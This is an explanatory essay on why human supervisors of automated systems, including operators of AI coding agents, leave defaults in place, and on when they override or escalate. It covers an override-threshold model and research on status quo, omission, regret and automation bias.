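# Default bias in people who supervise automated systems: why they leave defaults in place, and what makes them override or escalate

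## What is a default, and when is it a mistake to leave one in place?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Examples include the automatic renewal of a subscription and the temperature an air conditioner keeps until somebody changes it. People tend to leave defaults alone. In supervised automation, the default is usually whatever the machine has selected or is already doing. Leaving it in place is sometimes a mistake but often the right thing to do, and an observer who sees only the outcome cannot easily tell which.

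Suppose an operator at a chemical plant supervises a program that controls a reactor. The program recommends holding the feed at its present rate, and will do so unless she intervenes. One of the reactor's two thermometers reads six degrees higher than the other. It may have drifted, or it may be next to a hot spot that the program doesn't detect because it uses the average reading.

She is the *operator*, a person who supervises an automated system and has the authority to intervene. If she cuts the feed, she *overrides* the program. An override is any act that replaces, blocks or reverses what the system recommends or does. If she rings the shift engineer, she *escalates*, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority, expertise or resources. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) described a "double bind" in which a pilot is responsible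 for the flight but lacks the power to take every control action it may need. The definition of an operator requires authority because it makes little sense to fault a person in that position for failing to override.

Suppose she leaves the feed alone. One possible influence is the *default effect*, the rise in an option's share of choices that comes from making it the default. In an invented example, if 60 of 100 operators hold the feed when holding is the default, and 45 of 100 comparable operators hold it when cutting is the default, the effect is 15 percentage points. Because the effect is a difference between groups, it can't be measured from her decision alone, and it doesn't identify the cause. *Status quo bias* is a stronger preference for the current state than its merits and the drawbacks of changing it justify. *Omission bias* is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal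 harm caused by not acting. With this bias, she would feel worse about a ruined batch if she had ruined it by cutting the feed than if she had ruined it by leaving the feed alone. *Automation bias* is following an automated cue, or treating the absence of one as a cue, instead of checking the evidence oneself. She would show it if she skipped comparing the thermometers because of the recommendation or because there was no alarm.

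All three biases favour holding the feed in her case, which makes them hard to separate. But if the program were about to raise the feed by itself, attachment to the present state would push her to stop it, while omission bias, the aversion to doing harm by acting, would push her to do nothing. And if the program recommended a cut that she had to make by pressing a button, automation bias would favour pressing it and omission bias would not.

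### Settings, filled-in answers and carrying on

The effect of doing nothing depends on where the default is. Some defaults are preset settings. An engineer may have set the alarm years ago to sound only when the thermometers differ by ten degrees, so a gap of six produces silence, and the night operator may not know that anybody chose the figure. Permission settings in software work the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code for a user) whose initial setting was to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic later changed that preset for several subscription plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced, so users on those plans who never open the settings now supervise the agent under a different arrangement.

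A pre-filled recommendation is a narrower kind of default. The plant's shift form, for example, might arrive with "hold feed" already ticked. The form isn't submitted until the operator signs it, so the default is what goes through if she signs without changing anything.

Continued operation is the easiest default to miss, because the operator gets no form or prompt when she has a choice to make. A reactor, for example, keeps running through every minute in which she could have stopped it.

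Designers can also choose, for each action, what the system does if the person supervising it doesn't respond. In an *approval-first* system, which older writing on automation calls management by consent, the system acts only after a person consents. In an *act-unless-stopped* system, or management by exception, the system acts unless a person vetoes or interrupts it. *Automation management strategies*, a study of airline pilots, makes the same distinction. One product can use both arrangements. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform of coding agents for scientific computing with a level called "approve", at which an agent edits files in the user's own project directories freely but needs approval to change anything elsewhere or submit a workflow. At the "autopilot" level, it acts without confirmation.

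Discussions of AI agents often overlook a consequence of this distinction. Under approval-first, the default is that an action does not happen. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times without reading has therefore overridden the default two hundred times, so the default effect in the strict sense cannot explain the clicks. This pattern is usually called *approval fatigue*, a decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar approval requests. It resembles passivity and may do the same damage, but changing only what happens when the user does nothing may not reduce it.

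### The steps of an intervention

To correct a wrong default, the operator has to notice the odd reading, judge what it means, decide what to do, and then act or escalate. Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at critical tasks, uses a similar breakdown. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (Whaley, Xing and colleagues, 2016), a review from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists five functions: detecting, understanding, decisionmaking, action and teamwork. Teamwork is the nearest match to escalation, but it is broader because it covers all the communication and leadership within a crew. A later NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, models the failure of a task through failures of such functions.

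The process can fail at any step. She may never look at the second thermometer, or she may notice the gap but attribute it to a worn sensor. She may think a hot spot is quite likely and still let the recommendation stand. She may decide to cut the feed but turn the wrong valve, which the NRC review, following the psychologist James Reason, calls a slip. Or she may take a phone call and forget to cut it, which is a lapse. She may intend to ring the engineer but not do it, or ring him but describe the problem so mildly that he goes back to sleep. The plant's record shows the same thing in each case, that the program recommended holding the feed and the feed held.

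Two air accidents that Olson describes show how much such cases can differ. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 over the Florida Everglades were preoccupied with a burned-out landing-gear indicator and did not notice that the plane was gradually descending into the ground. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 knew something was wrong. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that made the autopilot try to climb away, and the pilots fought it through the controls, but the design at that time did not let them overpower it that way. They did not work out that they had to disengage it, and 264 people died. Louder warnings might have helped the first crew, but the second needed an explanation of what the autopilot was doing and a way to overpower it through the controls.

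The steps do not always happen in order. The NRC review treats its functions as overlapping and looping, and an operator might well call the engineer before forming her own view. A person can also fail to judge an action because the system hasn't shown them enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an approval prompt that shows only the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so even a user who reads it carefully can't judge whether to approve the command.

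In another case that ends with the feed held, she notices the gap but rightly leaves the program alone because she judges a hot spot very unlikely. To tell this case from the failures, we need a standard for when she should step in.

### The override threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system is wrong, given what the operator can see. Let *L* be the cost of leaving a wrong default in place and *F* the cost of overriding a right one. Leaving the default alone costs *L* if the system is wrong and nothing if it is right, so its expected cost is *pL*. Overriding costs *F* if the system is right and nothing if it is wrong, an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. She should override when

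*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *L*) > *F*, and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

The quantity on the right is the *override threshold*, the probability that the system is wrong above which overriding has a smaller expected loss than leaving it alone. Suppose a needless cut in the feed loses one hour of production and an untreated hot spot loses nineteen. Then *F* = 1, *L* = 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At a 10% chance of a hot spot, the expected loss is 1.9 hours if she leaves the feed alone and 0.9 if she cuts it. At 2% the figures are 0.38 and 0.98, so she should leave it alone. If she cuts the feed when the chance is just above 5%, about nineteen in twenty of those cuts will be needless, but she will still lose less production on average than if she had left it alone.

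Physicians have long used the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *F* gives the earlier expression.

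The word "net" matters because overriding usually has some drawback even when the system is wrong. If every override adds a fixed burden *c* in time and paperwork, the threshold becomes (*F* + *c*)/(*F* + *L*), and with *c* = 1 it doubles to 10%. If instead cutting the feed would avert only half the damage, *L* falls to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. An operator who hesitates because overriding is laborious, or because it probably comes too late, may therefore be weighing the losses correctly.

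The option to escalate changes the calculation again. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first and derived two thresholds, between which testing is the best choice. Calling the engineer can serve as the test. Suppose he always answers in time, is always right, and takes 0.2 hours to consult. Calling is then better than leaving the feed alone once *p* passes 0.2/19, about 1%, and better than cutting the feed outright until *p* reaches 80%. Real engineers are slower and less reliable, which narrows this range, but when consulting them takes little time, the probability at which to ask for help can be well below the probability at which to override.

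The formula also requires the probability and the stakes to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot. An analyst who defined "the program was wrong" as "there was an accident" would likewise count the accident twice, in both *p* and *L*.

### Reluctance, and what an override rate can show

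*Reluctance* here means demanding more evidence than the threshold requires. If the threshold is a 5% chance of a hot spot but an operator will cut the feed only at 30%, she is reluctant, and every case she leaves alone between those two figures is a mistake. Omission bias could produce this by inflating *F*, and status quo bias could do so by adding an imaginary drawback to change. Automation bias more naturally distorts *p*, because the operator never forms her own estimate or forms one that relies on the program. An operator who puts *p* at 1% when the evidence supports 20% has misjudged the situation, but she may not be reluctant.

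Whether a person counts as reluctant depends on whose costs go into the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for a patient who weighs the harms of treatment more or less heavily than the harms of disease. Similarly, if a needless cut counts double for the operator because her manager complains about lost production, her threshold rises from 5% to 2/21, about 9.5%. She then waits too long by the plant's costs but not by her own, and the fault may lie in how the plant treats her. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that the original model's thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones clinicians act on. Such a gap can mean that people err, or that the analyst has left out something they rightly care about.

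An operator's override rate doesn't show how well she supervises a program, because it doesn't show which recommendations she overrides. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations. In 990 of them the readings agree and the chance of error is 0.1%; in the other 10 the readings conflict and the chance is 20%. If overriding is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 5%, a perfect operator overrides just the 10 doubtful cases, and her expected loss is about 27 hours. A colleague who overrides 10 of the other cases and accepts the doubtful ones also has an override rate of 1%, but his expected loss is about 67 hours, which is worse than the 57 hours from never overriding at all. Needless overrides don't prove that an operator is too cautious either, since about eight of the perfect operator's ten would turn out to have been unnecessary.

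*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a machine's recommendation from how well they tell good recommendations from bad, and compares their results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. This is fairer than judging each decision by its outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under these definitions, an operator who leaves in place a default with a 1% chance of being wrong has over-relied whenever it turns out to be wrong, even though she decided correctly given what she could see.

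A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of prompts should be refused, a user who judged every prompt correctly would also approve 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

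To learn more, an investigator has to know which cases were bad. One way is to use a *planted error*, a known fault inserted to measure how often reviewers catch it. The software developer Simon Willison describes a test in which one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and a vendor recorded whether the person approved it. An approval is plainly a miss, but it doesn't show whether the person failed to read the command, read it without understanding it, or understood it and trusted the agent anyway. Finding that out requires some further record of what the person looked at and thought.

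## How much do defaults change what people choose?

In experiments with yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raises the share of people who choose it by about 27 percentage points on average. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) calculated this average in *When and why defaults influence decisions* by pooling the comparisons they could find. Individual results vary widely, and most concern what people want, whereas an operator usually has to judge whether a machine is right.

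### Choices with a status quo

The experimental work on the status quo began with Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury securities and municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and the student could keep the portfolio or change it, with taxes and commissions too small to matter. Each student answered only one version of each question, so the comparison is between groups.

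Of the 28 students who saw the neutral version, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of the 19 who had inherited municipal bonds and 21% of the 92 who had inherited something else. These groups were small, but in 46 of the 66 comparisons across the questionnaire, an option was likewise most popular when it was the status quo, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when it was an alternative to the status quo.

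Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to their results. If *N* is an option's share in the neutral version, its share is about 0.17 + 0.83*N* as the status quo and about 0.83*N* as an alternative. If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the one made the status quo gets about 59% and the other about 41%. The status quo advantage is largest for unpopular options, but the line probably exaggerates it for them. An option with 9% support would get about 25% as the status quo according to the line, but in their four-option questions, the five options with neutral shares below 10% got only 11% to 17%. These observed shares are more useful when an operator faces a plainly bad default, since few people would choose it from scratch.

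Strictly speaking, these experiments measure status quo bias rather than the default effect. The students had to tick a box even to keep what they had, so no option took effect if they did nothing.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 people each, registering their plans in advance. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They found the effect again in three questions, which asked people to divide a road-safety budget, invest the inheritance and choose among college jobs. In the budget question, the odds of choosing an option were generally at least two and a half times as high when it was the status quo as when it was an alternative. The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, gave little support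 for the effect, although the original study had found it for every colour.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing a car's colour only requires telling the dealer, while changing jobs means moving and rebuilding a social life. If they are right, some of the apparent bias in these questionnaires is a reasonable response to difficulties that the questions leave out. However, they thought of this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by varying the difficulty of switching.

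Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices, where doing nothing has a consequence. Harvard employees could change their health plan each year, but in a typical year fewer than 4% did. New employees had no plan to keep, so they served as a comparison group. Among people aged 32 to 41, 12% of recent enrollees were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The three other age groups showed similar gaps.

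Some of those long-standing members may have had a good reason to stay, since Blue Cross let them choose their own doctor. When a cheaper version of the plan offered the same choice, 466 of them switched to it within a year, equal to about 5% of enrollees across all plans. They were evidently willing to switch when they didn't have to give up something they valued.

### Pensions and organ donation

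Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement savings plan that many American employers offer. Employees could opt out. Participation was significantly higher among employees hired under the new rule than among those hired before it. Jachimowicz and colleagues put the increase at 50%. Many of the new employees also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

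Keeping the preset contribution rate could undo the gain from higher participation. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea on simulations from an earlier draft, in which total savings under automatic enrolment could, after only a few years, fall below those in a traditional plan where employees make an active decision. Presumably some people who would have chosen a higher rate settled for the preset one. The default can therefore hurt these people while helping those who would otherwise have done nothing.

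The most familiar figure in this literature comes from Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donation across countries. As Jachimowicz and colleagues describe it, the percentage of people signed up as donors was in the high nineties in countries where people are donors unless they opt out, but only in the tens where they have to opt in.

These percentages measure registered consent, and a huge gap in consent does not imply an equally large gap in transplants. In an opt-out country, a person who has never thought about donation counts as consenting, so the percentage reflects the legal rule as well as people's decisions. A transplant also requires a death that leaves the organs usable and a hospital that can recover them, and in many places doctors will consult the family.

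A comparison of countries also cannot isolate the effect of the default as a randomised experiment can, because countries differ in other respects, including how hard they make it to opt out. Jachimowicz and colleagues give the example of Chile, which at first let people opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card and later required a notarised statement.

### The average and the spread

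Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, drawn from 35 articles with 73,675 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after they adjusted for several results coming from the same article. They excluded comparisons with forced choice, in which people must pick something, so the average doesn't show whether a default does better or worse than requiring a decision.

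The statistic *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. If savings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group saved more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages to the same scale, on which a *d* of 0.68 corresponds to a rise from 33% to 67%, or from 5% to about 29%. The average rise of 27 points comes from the 38 yes-or-no comparisons.

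The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the effect of a new default could easily fall outside it. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction and ten showed no significant effect. In the other two, people chose the option significantly less often when it was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation among results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

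They then looked for features associated with larger effects. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. Two trained coders also rated whether each default would look like a recommendation or the status quo, and whether it made one option easier to choose. Effects were larger when the default looked like a recommendation, by 0.32 for each step on a scale from 0 to 2, and when it looked like the status quo, by 0.31. Ease made no detectable difference, but it varied little across the studies, and none included a hurdle like Chile's notarised statement.

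The evidence for these findings about features is much weaker than the evidence that defaults matter. Both of the coders' positive results were only just statistically significant, and the one for the status quo was no longer significant under an alternative calculation. The coders also had to guess what participants thought, since few of the original researchers had asked. Even with all the features included, over 90% of the variation reflected differences between studies.

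*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that defaults influence choices most when people care little about the choice, as with search engines, and less when they hold strong and divided views, as on the environment. Similarly, in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, students with a stronger preference for an option showed less bias.

### Publication bias and the long run

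The average effect in published studies will be too high if journals prefer striking results, a problem called publication bias. Researchers, including Mertens and colleagues and Maier and colleagues in 2022, have disputed how much this affects work on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge, but evidence about nudges in general may not apply to them. DellaVigna and Linos, cited in *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), found that nudges run by government teams had smaller effects than those in academic journals. They attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to publication bias, but they had excluded nudges that change a default.

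Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether their average effect was inflated because small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. A method that estimates which results are missing added eight, which raised the average to 0.80, whereas adding missing weak results would have lowered it. A second test found no significant lopsidedness in the results, but they warn that this test is unreliable when results vary as much as these do, so inflation remains possible.

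The evidence that default effects shrink over time is stronger, at least for pensions. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they extrapolated from employees' first year and assumed that 85% would accept the automatic increases, as the early research suggested, they estimated that saving rose by 2.6% of income. Their full long-run estimate was a rise of 0.6% of income.

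Part of the shrinkage came from people changing their minds. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions faster and closed much of the gap. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows a similar catch-up in participation, which rose from about 25% after one month to 80% by the twentieth among workers hired before automatic enrolment. Many people also turned down the automatic increases. Across 21 firms studied by Choi and colleagues, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

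The rest of the shrinkage reflects what happened when employees left their jobs more than how strongly the default influenced their choices. Many left before they had worked long enough to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. A default can therefore change what people choose but have less effect than hoped on the outcome it was meant to improve.

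Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms are a small sample. Acceptance of automatic increases was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When they used those rates, the estimated gain rose to 0.9% of income for automatic increases alone and 1.1% for increases combined with automatic enrolment, still far below the estimates from older methods.

### From savers to operators

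The default effect may not shrink for operators as it did for pension savers, because much of that shrinkage depended on savers using the years they had to reconsider. When a decision is hard to reverse, the short-run effect is what matters. The operator at the chemical plant may have ten minutes before a hot spot damages the reactor. If she leaves the feed alone for that long, cutting it later in the shift won't prevent the damage.

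Most of these studies also concern preferences, so we can't infer from a large default effect how many people made a mistake. A student who keeps the municipal bonds isn't wrong to like them. But the plant's program is either right or wrong about the feed, and whether a default effect does harm depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose that making the program's choice the default raised acceptance by 27 points for right and wrong recommendations alike, and that, as before, a needless override loses one hour and an uncorrected error loses nineteen. Over 1,000 recommendations, the default would save 162 hours if 2% of them were wrong and lose 270 hours if 10% were. At 5%, the override threshold, the gains and losses would cancel out. A competent operator should be less influenced by the default when the program is wrong, but we can't learn from studies of preferences whether that is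 so.

Operators make similar decisions repeatedly, often with feedback, while most of the experiments asked for a single answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser came closest to repetition with a task in which students leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years. The forecast was good for one year and bad for the other, and changing the fleet between years cost nothing. In one version, 87% chose a large fleet for the good year when it came first, but only 66% did when it came second, after many had leased a small fleet for the bad year. Two of the task's four versions produced significant effects of this kind. The other two did not, and in one of them the differences were in the opposite direction. Making two decisions on paper is also very different from supervising a system through a night shift.

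It is also unclear whether people treat a default differently when someone else bears the consequences. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference between choices that mainly benefited the chooser and choices that mainly benefited others. But the choices for others in this literature include donating money or agreeing to donate organs, which people do without years of training or the risk of losing a licence. Training and accountability might make an operator more willing to reject a bad default, or more anxious about being blamed for a needless override.

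The two defaults are also based on different information. A company that presets a 3% contribution knows little about any particular employee's finances, whereas a program that recommends holding the feed has used that night's readings from the reactor. Its recommendation is therefore some evidence that holding is right, and an operator who gives it weight may be reasoning well. If defaults are stronger when they look like recommendations, the default effect could be larger in a control room than on a pension form, and a larger share of it could be justified.

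Experiments may also understate the effect of defaults. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always listed the alternatives, while in ordinary life people may not notice that they have a choice. The same is often true of an operator whose default is to let the system keep running.

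## Why do people leave a default in place?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people keep a default. Switching takes effort, the default may look like advice, and giving it up may feel like a loss. Omission bias may also hold people back, or they may expect to regret acting more than not acting. The reason matters because an easier override button won't help an operator who treats the machine's choice as expert advice.

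### The effort of switching

Effort includes both the physical trouble of changing an option and the mental work of deciding what one wants. If physical trouble keeps people with a default, the default effect should shrink as switching gets easier. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) studied a choice in which switching took almost no trouble. Online participants imagined that a contractor had finished remodelling their home and installed 18 light bulbs. Some participants had incandescent bulbs, which cost $9 in total, and others had compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost $54 but use much less electricity. The contractor offered to swap them for the other kind without charging for labour.

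In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were. In the second, with 126 participants, the figures were 47% and 24%. A default can therefore shift choices by about 23 points even when switching takes little effort.

Mental effort is harder to rule out. In the first experiment, people who said they had chosen an option because it was easier were no more likely to have kept the default. In the second they were more likely, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reasons participants listed for and against each bulb. Dinner and colleagues measured effort but did not vary it, so their results don't show how much effort matters when switching is laborious, as it was in Chile, where people who did not want to be organ donors needed a notarised statement.

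### The default as advice

A person may also keep a default because they assume that whoever chose it had a reason. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects occur partly because the choice of default can reveal what the policymaker favours.

A replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a group with no default. These participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. A default of not enrolling also seemed closer to having no default than a default of enrolling did. If the same holds in a control room, an operator would read more advice into a form with "cut feed" already ticked than into a reactor that is still running. Implied advice would then better explain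 why operators leave pre-filled answers in place than why they leave a process running.

If people follow a default because they trust whoever set it, they should move away from it when they distrust that person. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites an experiment by Brown and Krishna on preset options for products such as computers and holiday packages, in which the default effect reversed among sceptical consumers. Neither the effort of switching nor a dislike of losses would produce this reversal.

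In the light-bulb experiments, by contrast, implied advice seemed to matter little. Participants who said they had chosen a bulb because the contractor appeared to want it were no more likely to have kept the default. But this is a weak test, because people don't always know why they chose something.

When people mistake a default for advice suited to them, the obvious remedy is to tell them it isn't. In a University of Chicago thesis, Desiraju reports three studies comparing ordinary defaults and forced choices with defaults that included a note explaining that people's preferences differ. For an operator, the equivalent might be a note that the program's recommendation uses the average temperature and ignores any gap between the thermometers.

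### The default as a reference point

People may also treat the default as something they already have. It then becomes their reference point, and they judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose by switching. Because people usually weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, this favors the default.

Dinner and colleagues used *query theory* to study why this happens. The theory holds that people consider the reasons for one option and then the reasons for the other, and that recalling the first set makes the second harder to recall. On this account, the default benefits because people think of its advantages first. As the theory predicts, participants with fluorescent bulbs already in place tended to list more reasons for fluorescent bulbs, and to list them earlier. In the first experiment, 6% of those whose reasons leaned most towards fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones,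 compared with 54% of the rest.

That association could also arise because people who already like a bulb find more reasons to choose it. In the third experiment, with 126 participants, Dinner and colleagues therefore told people which reasons to list first. The default effect was 39 points when participants began with reasons favouring the bulbs already in place, but seven points and not statistically significant when they began with reasons favouring the alternative. Dinner and colleagues concluded that reversing the order had eliminated the default effect.

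The figures suggest a weaker conclusion, that thinking about the alternative first can offset a default but much of the default's influence comes from something else. If the default worked only by changing which reasons people thought of first, choices should have followed the order the researchers imposed, whichever bulbs were in place, and the 39-point gap should have become about as large in the opposite direction. Instead, averaged over the two orders, having a bulb already in place raised its share by 23 points, or by 16 if the seven-point difference ran against the default. These estimates are rough, because each group had only about 30 people.

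It is also unclear which bias the experiments measured. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, recommended a plan by Yam and Feldman for a new study of about 1,500 people. Yam and Feldman argue that Dinner and colleagues tested status quo bias, because the bulbs were already in the ceiling. Their study would vary the installed bulbs and the questionnaire's preset answer separately. One reviewer of an earlier version objected that the preset answer was on a preference scale, not on the choice itself, so even this design might not isolate the default effect.

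### Harm done by acting

When a change will happen unless somebody prevents it, status quo bias favors preventing the change, while omission bias favors letting it happen. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) used hypothetical scenarios of this kind to separate the two.

In Ritov and Baron's experiments, participants preferred doing nothing even when that changed the status quo. They also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome that followed from action than to one that followed from inaction, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. They showed no status quo bias in a task where they only had to say what would make two options equally attractive, so neither option required an action. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias causes at least part of what looks like attachment to the status quo.

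Kahneman and Miller's *norm theory* offers an explanation. As *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* summarises it, people treat doing nothing as normal and compare the result of an action with what would otherwise have happened. A bad result therefore looks like damage when it comes from acting, but neutral when it comes from doing nothing. By the same reasoning, a person who acts should get some credit for a good result. Baron and Ritov (1994) found some support for this in *Reference points and omission bias*. Participants always judged acts more harshly than omissions when the result was the worse of two outcomes, but the difference shrank or reversed when it was the better one.

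Omission bias should therefore be strongest when an operator doubts that an override will help. *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021) similarly reports that, in earlier research, people preferred inaction when acting had drawbacks or an uncertain outcome.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated, with 313 people, a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. Participants again rated harm as more immoral, and assigned more responsibility for it, when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act.

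*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission bias of *g* = 0.45 (95% CI 0.14 to 0.77), on roughly the same scale as the *d* used for default effects. Some tests pointed to publication bias. The effect was also stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Operators have to make decisions, so the average probably overstates how much omission bias alone would hold them back. It may be a better guide to how colleagues will judge them afterwards, which operators could take into account when deciding.

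### Regret

Anticipated regret could produce the same reluctance even if nobody else judged the decision. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky (1982), one investor considers moving his shares from company A to company B but decides against it. Another moves his from B to A. Both then learn that they would have been $1,200 better off holding B. Most people expect the investor who switched to feel more regret.

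*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a systematic review, suggests why keeping the status quo might protect people from regret. People who change course have probably compared the options in more detail, so they can more easily imagine having chosen differently. They may also feel more responsible for the result because they considered more options. If so, an operator who weighs every alternative before cutting the feed risks more regret than a colleague who never considers them.

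Whether people expect action to bring more regret than inaction depends on whether the person had a reason to change. In *At Least I Tried*, when the story included a trigger for change, participants were less likely to say that the person who had acted would feel more regret than the person who had not. The trigger had a larger effect on participants who focused on gains and achievement than on those who focused on avoiding losses.

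This is encouraging for supervised automation, because an alarm or a conflicting reading is such a trigger. An operator who cuts the feed after an alarm can tell herself that she had to do something, and she might well feel worse if she had ignored it. If the alarm is set to go off at a gap of ten degrees and she cuts the feed at six, she can't tell herself that. Anticipated regret should therefore be most likely to keep a bad default in place when the warning signs are weak.

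### Difficult decisions

Fleming and colleagues (2010) had participants watch a ball land on a virtual tennis court and judge whether it was in or out. Each trial began with one answer preset. Participants accepted it by continuing to hold down a key and rejected it by pressing a different key. They favoured the preset answer when the ball landed close to the line, but not when the call was easy. They also made more errors when they accepted the preset answer than when they rejected it. Rejecting it took the same finger movement on every trial, so physical effort can't explain why participants favoured the default only on difficult calls.

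The researchers described this with a model from *signal detection theory*, in which a person makes a judgment by comparing a noisy impression with a cut-off. A ball that is out usually looks further out than one that is in, but near the line the two can look the same. The preset answer shifts the cut-off, so a person needs a stronger impression to reject it.

Suppose a preset answer is right half the time, and presetting it lowers people's cut-off for accepting it by 0.3 standard deviations. On easy calls, where people's average impressions of right and wrong answers are four standard deviations apart, they would accept the preset answer 52% of the time. On difficult calls, where the averages are one standard deviation apart, they would accept it 60% of the time with the same shift. About 35% of those acceptances would be wrong, compared with 27% of rejections.

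An operator could thus appear unbiased on routine nights and still favor the program when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when her judgment matters most. A test that used only obvious faults would not detect this bias.

A similar line-call experiment, described in NEJM Clinician, connects difficulty with regret. After each call, the 17 adults learned whether they had been right. They tended to stay with their previous answer, and the researchers linked this tendency to brain activity after an error on the trial before. The sample was small, and a link with brain activity does not establish that regret caused the bias.

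Fleming and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains and found that the subthalamic nucleus was more active when people rejected the preset answer on difficult trials. In *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go*, electrical stimulation of this region reversed a bias towards inaction in people with Parkinson's disease. This is better evidence than the scans that the region helps people overcome inaction, but the result may not apply to healthy operators because Parkinson's disease impairs movement.

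### Short deadlines

Time pressure might have a similar effect to difficulty, since a person who can't decide in time keeps whatever is already selected. White and colleagues tested this in four experiments by asking people whether they would donate a ten-cent bonus to charity. The preselected answer was to donate for some people and to keep the money for others.

The first experiment, with 122 people, measured how long they took to decide. Overall, the default made almost no difference, with 50% donating when donation was the default and 48% when it was not. People who decided in under 1.6 seconds were more likely to donate if donation was the default, while those who took longer than 3.9 seconds were less likely to. Quick and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so in the other three experiments White and colleagues randomly gave people either two seconds or unlimited time.

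In the second experiment, 119 people imagined making the donation. With two seconds to decide, 73% donated when donation was the default and 31% when it was not. With unlimited time, the figures were 50% and 57%. In the third experiment, with 222 people, the figures were 86% and 32% with two seconds, and 74% and 57% with unlimited time.

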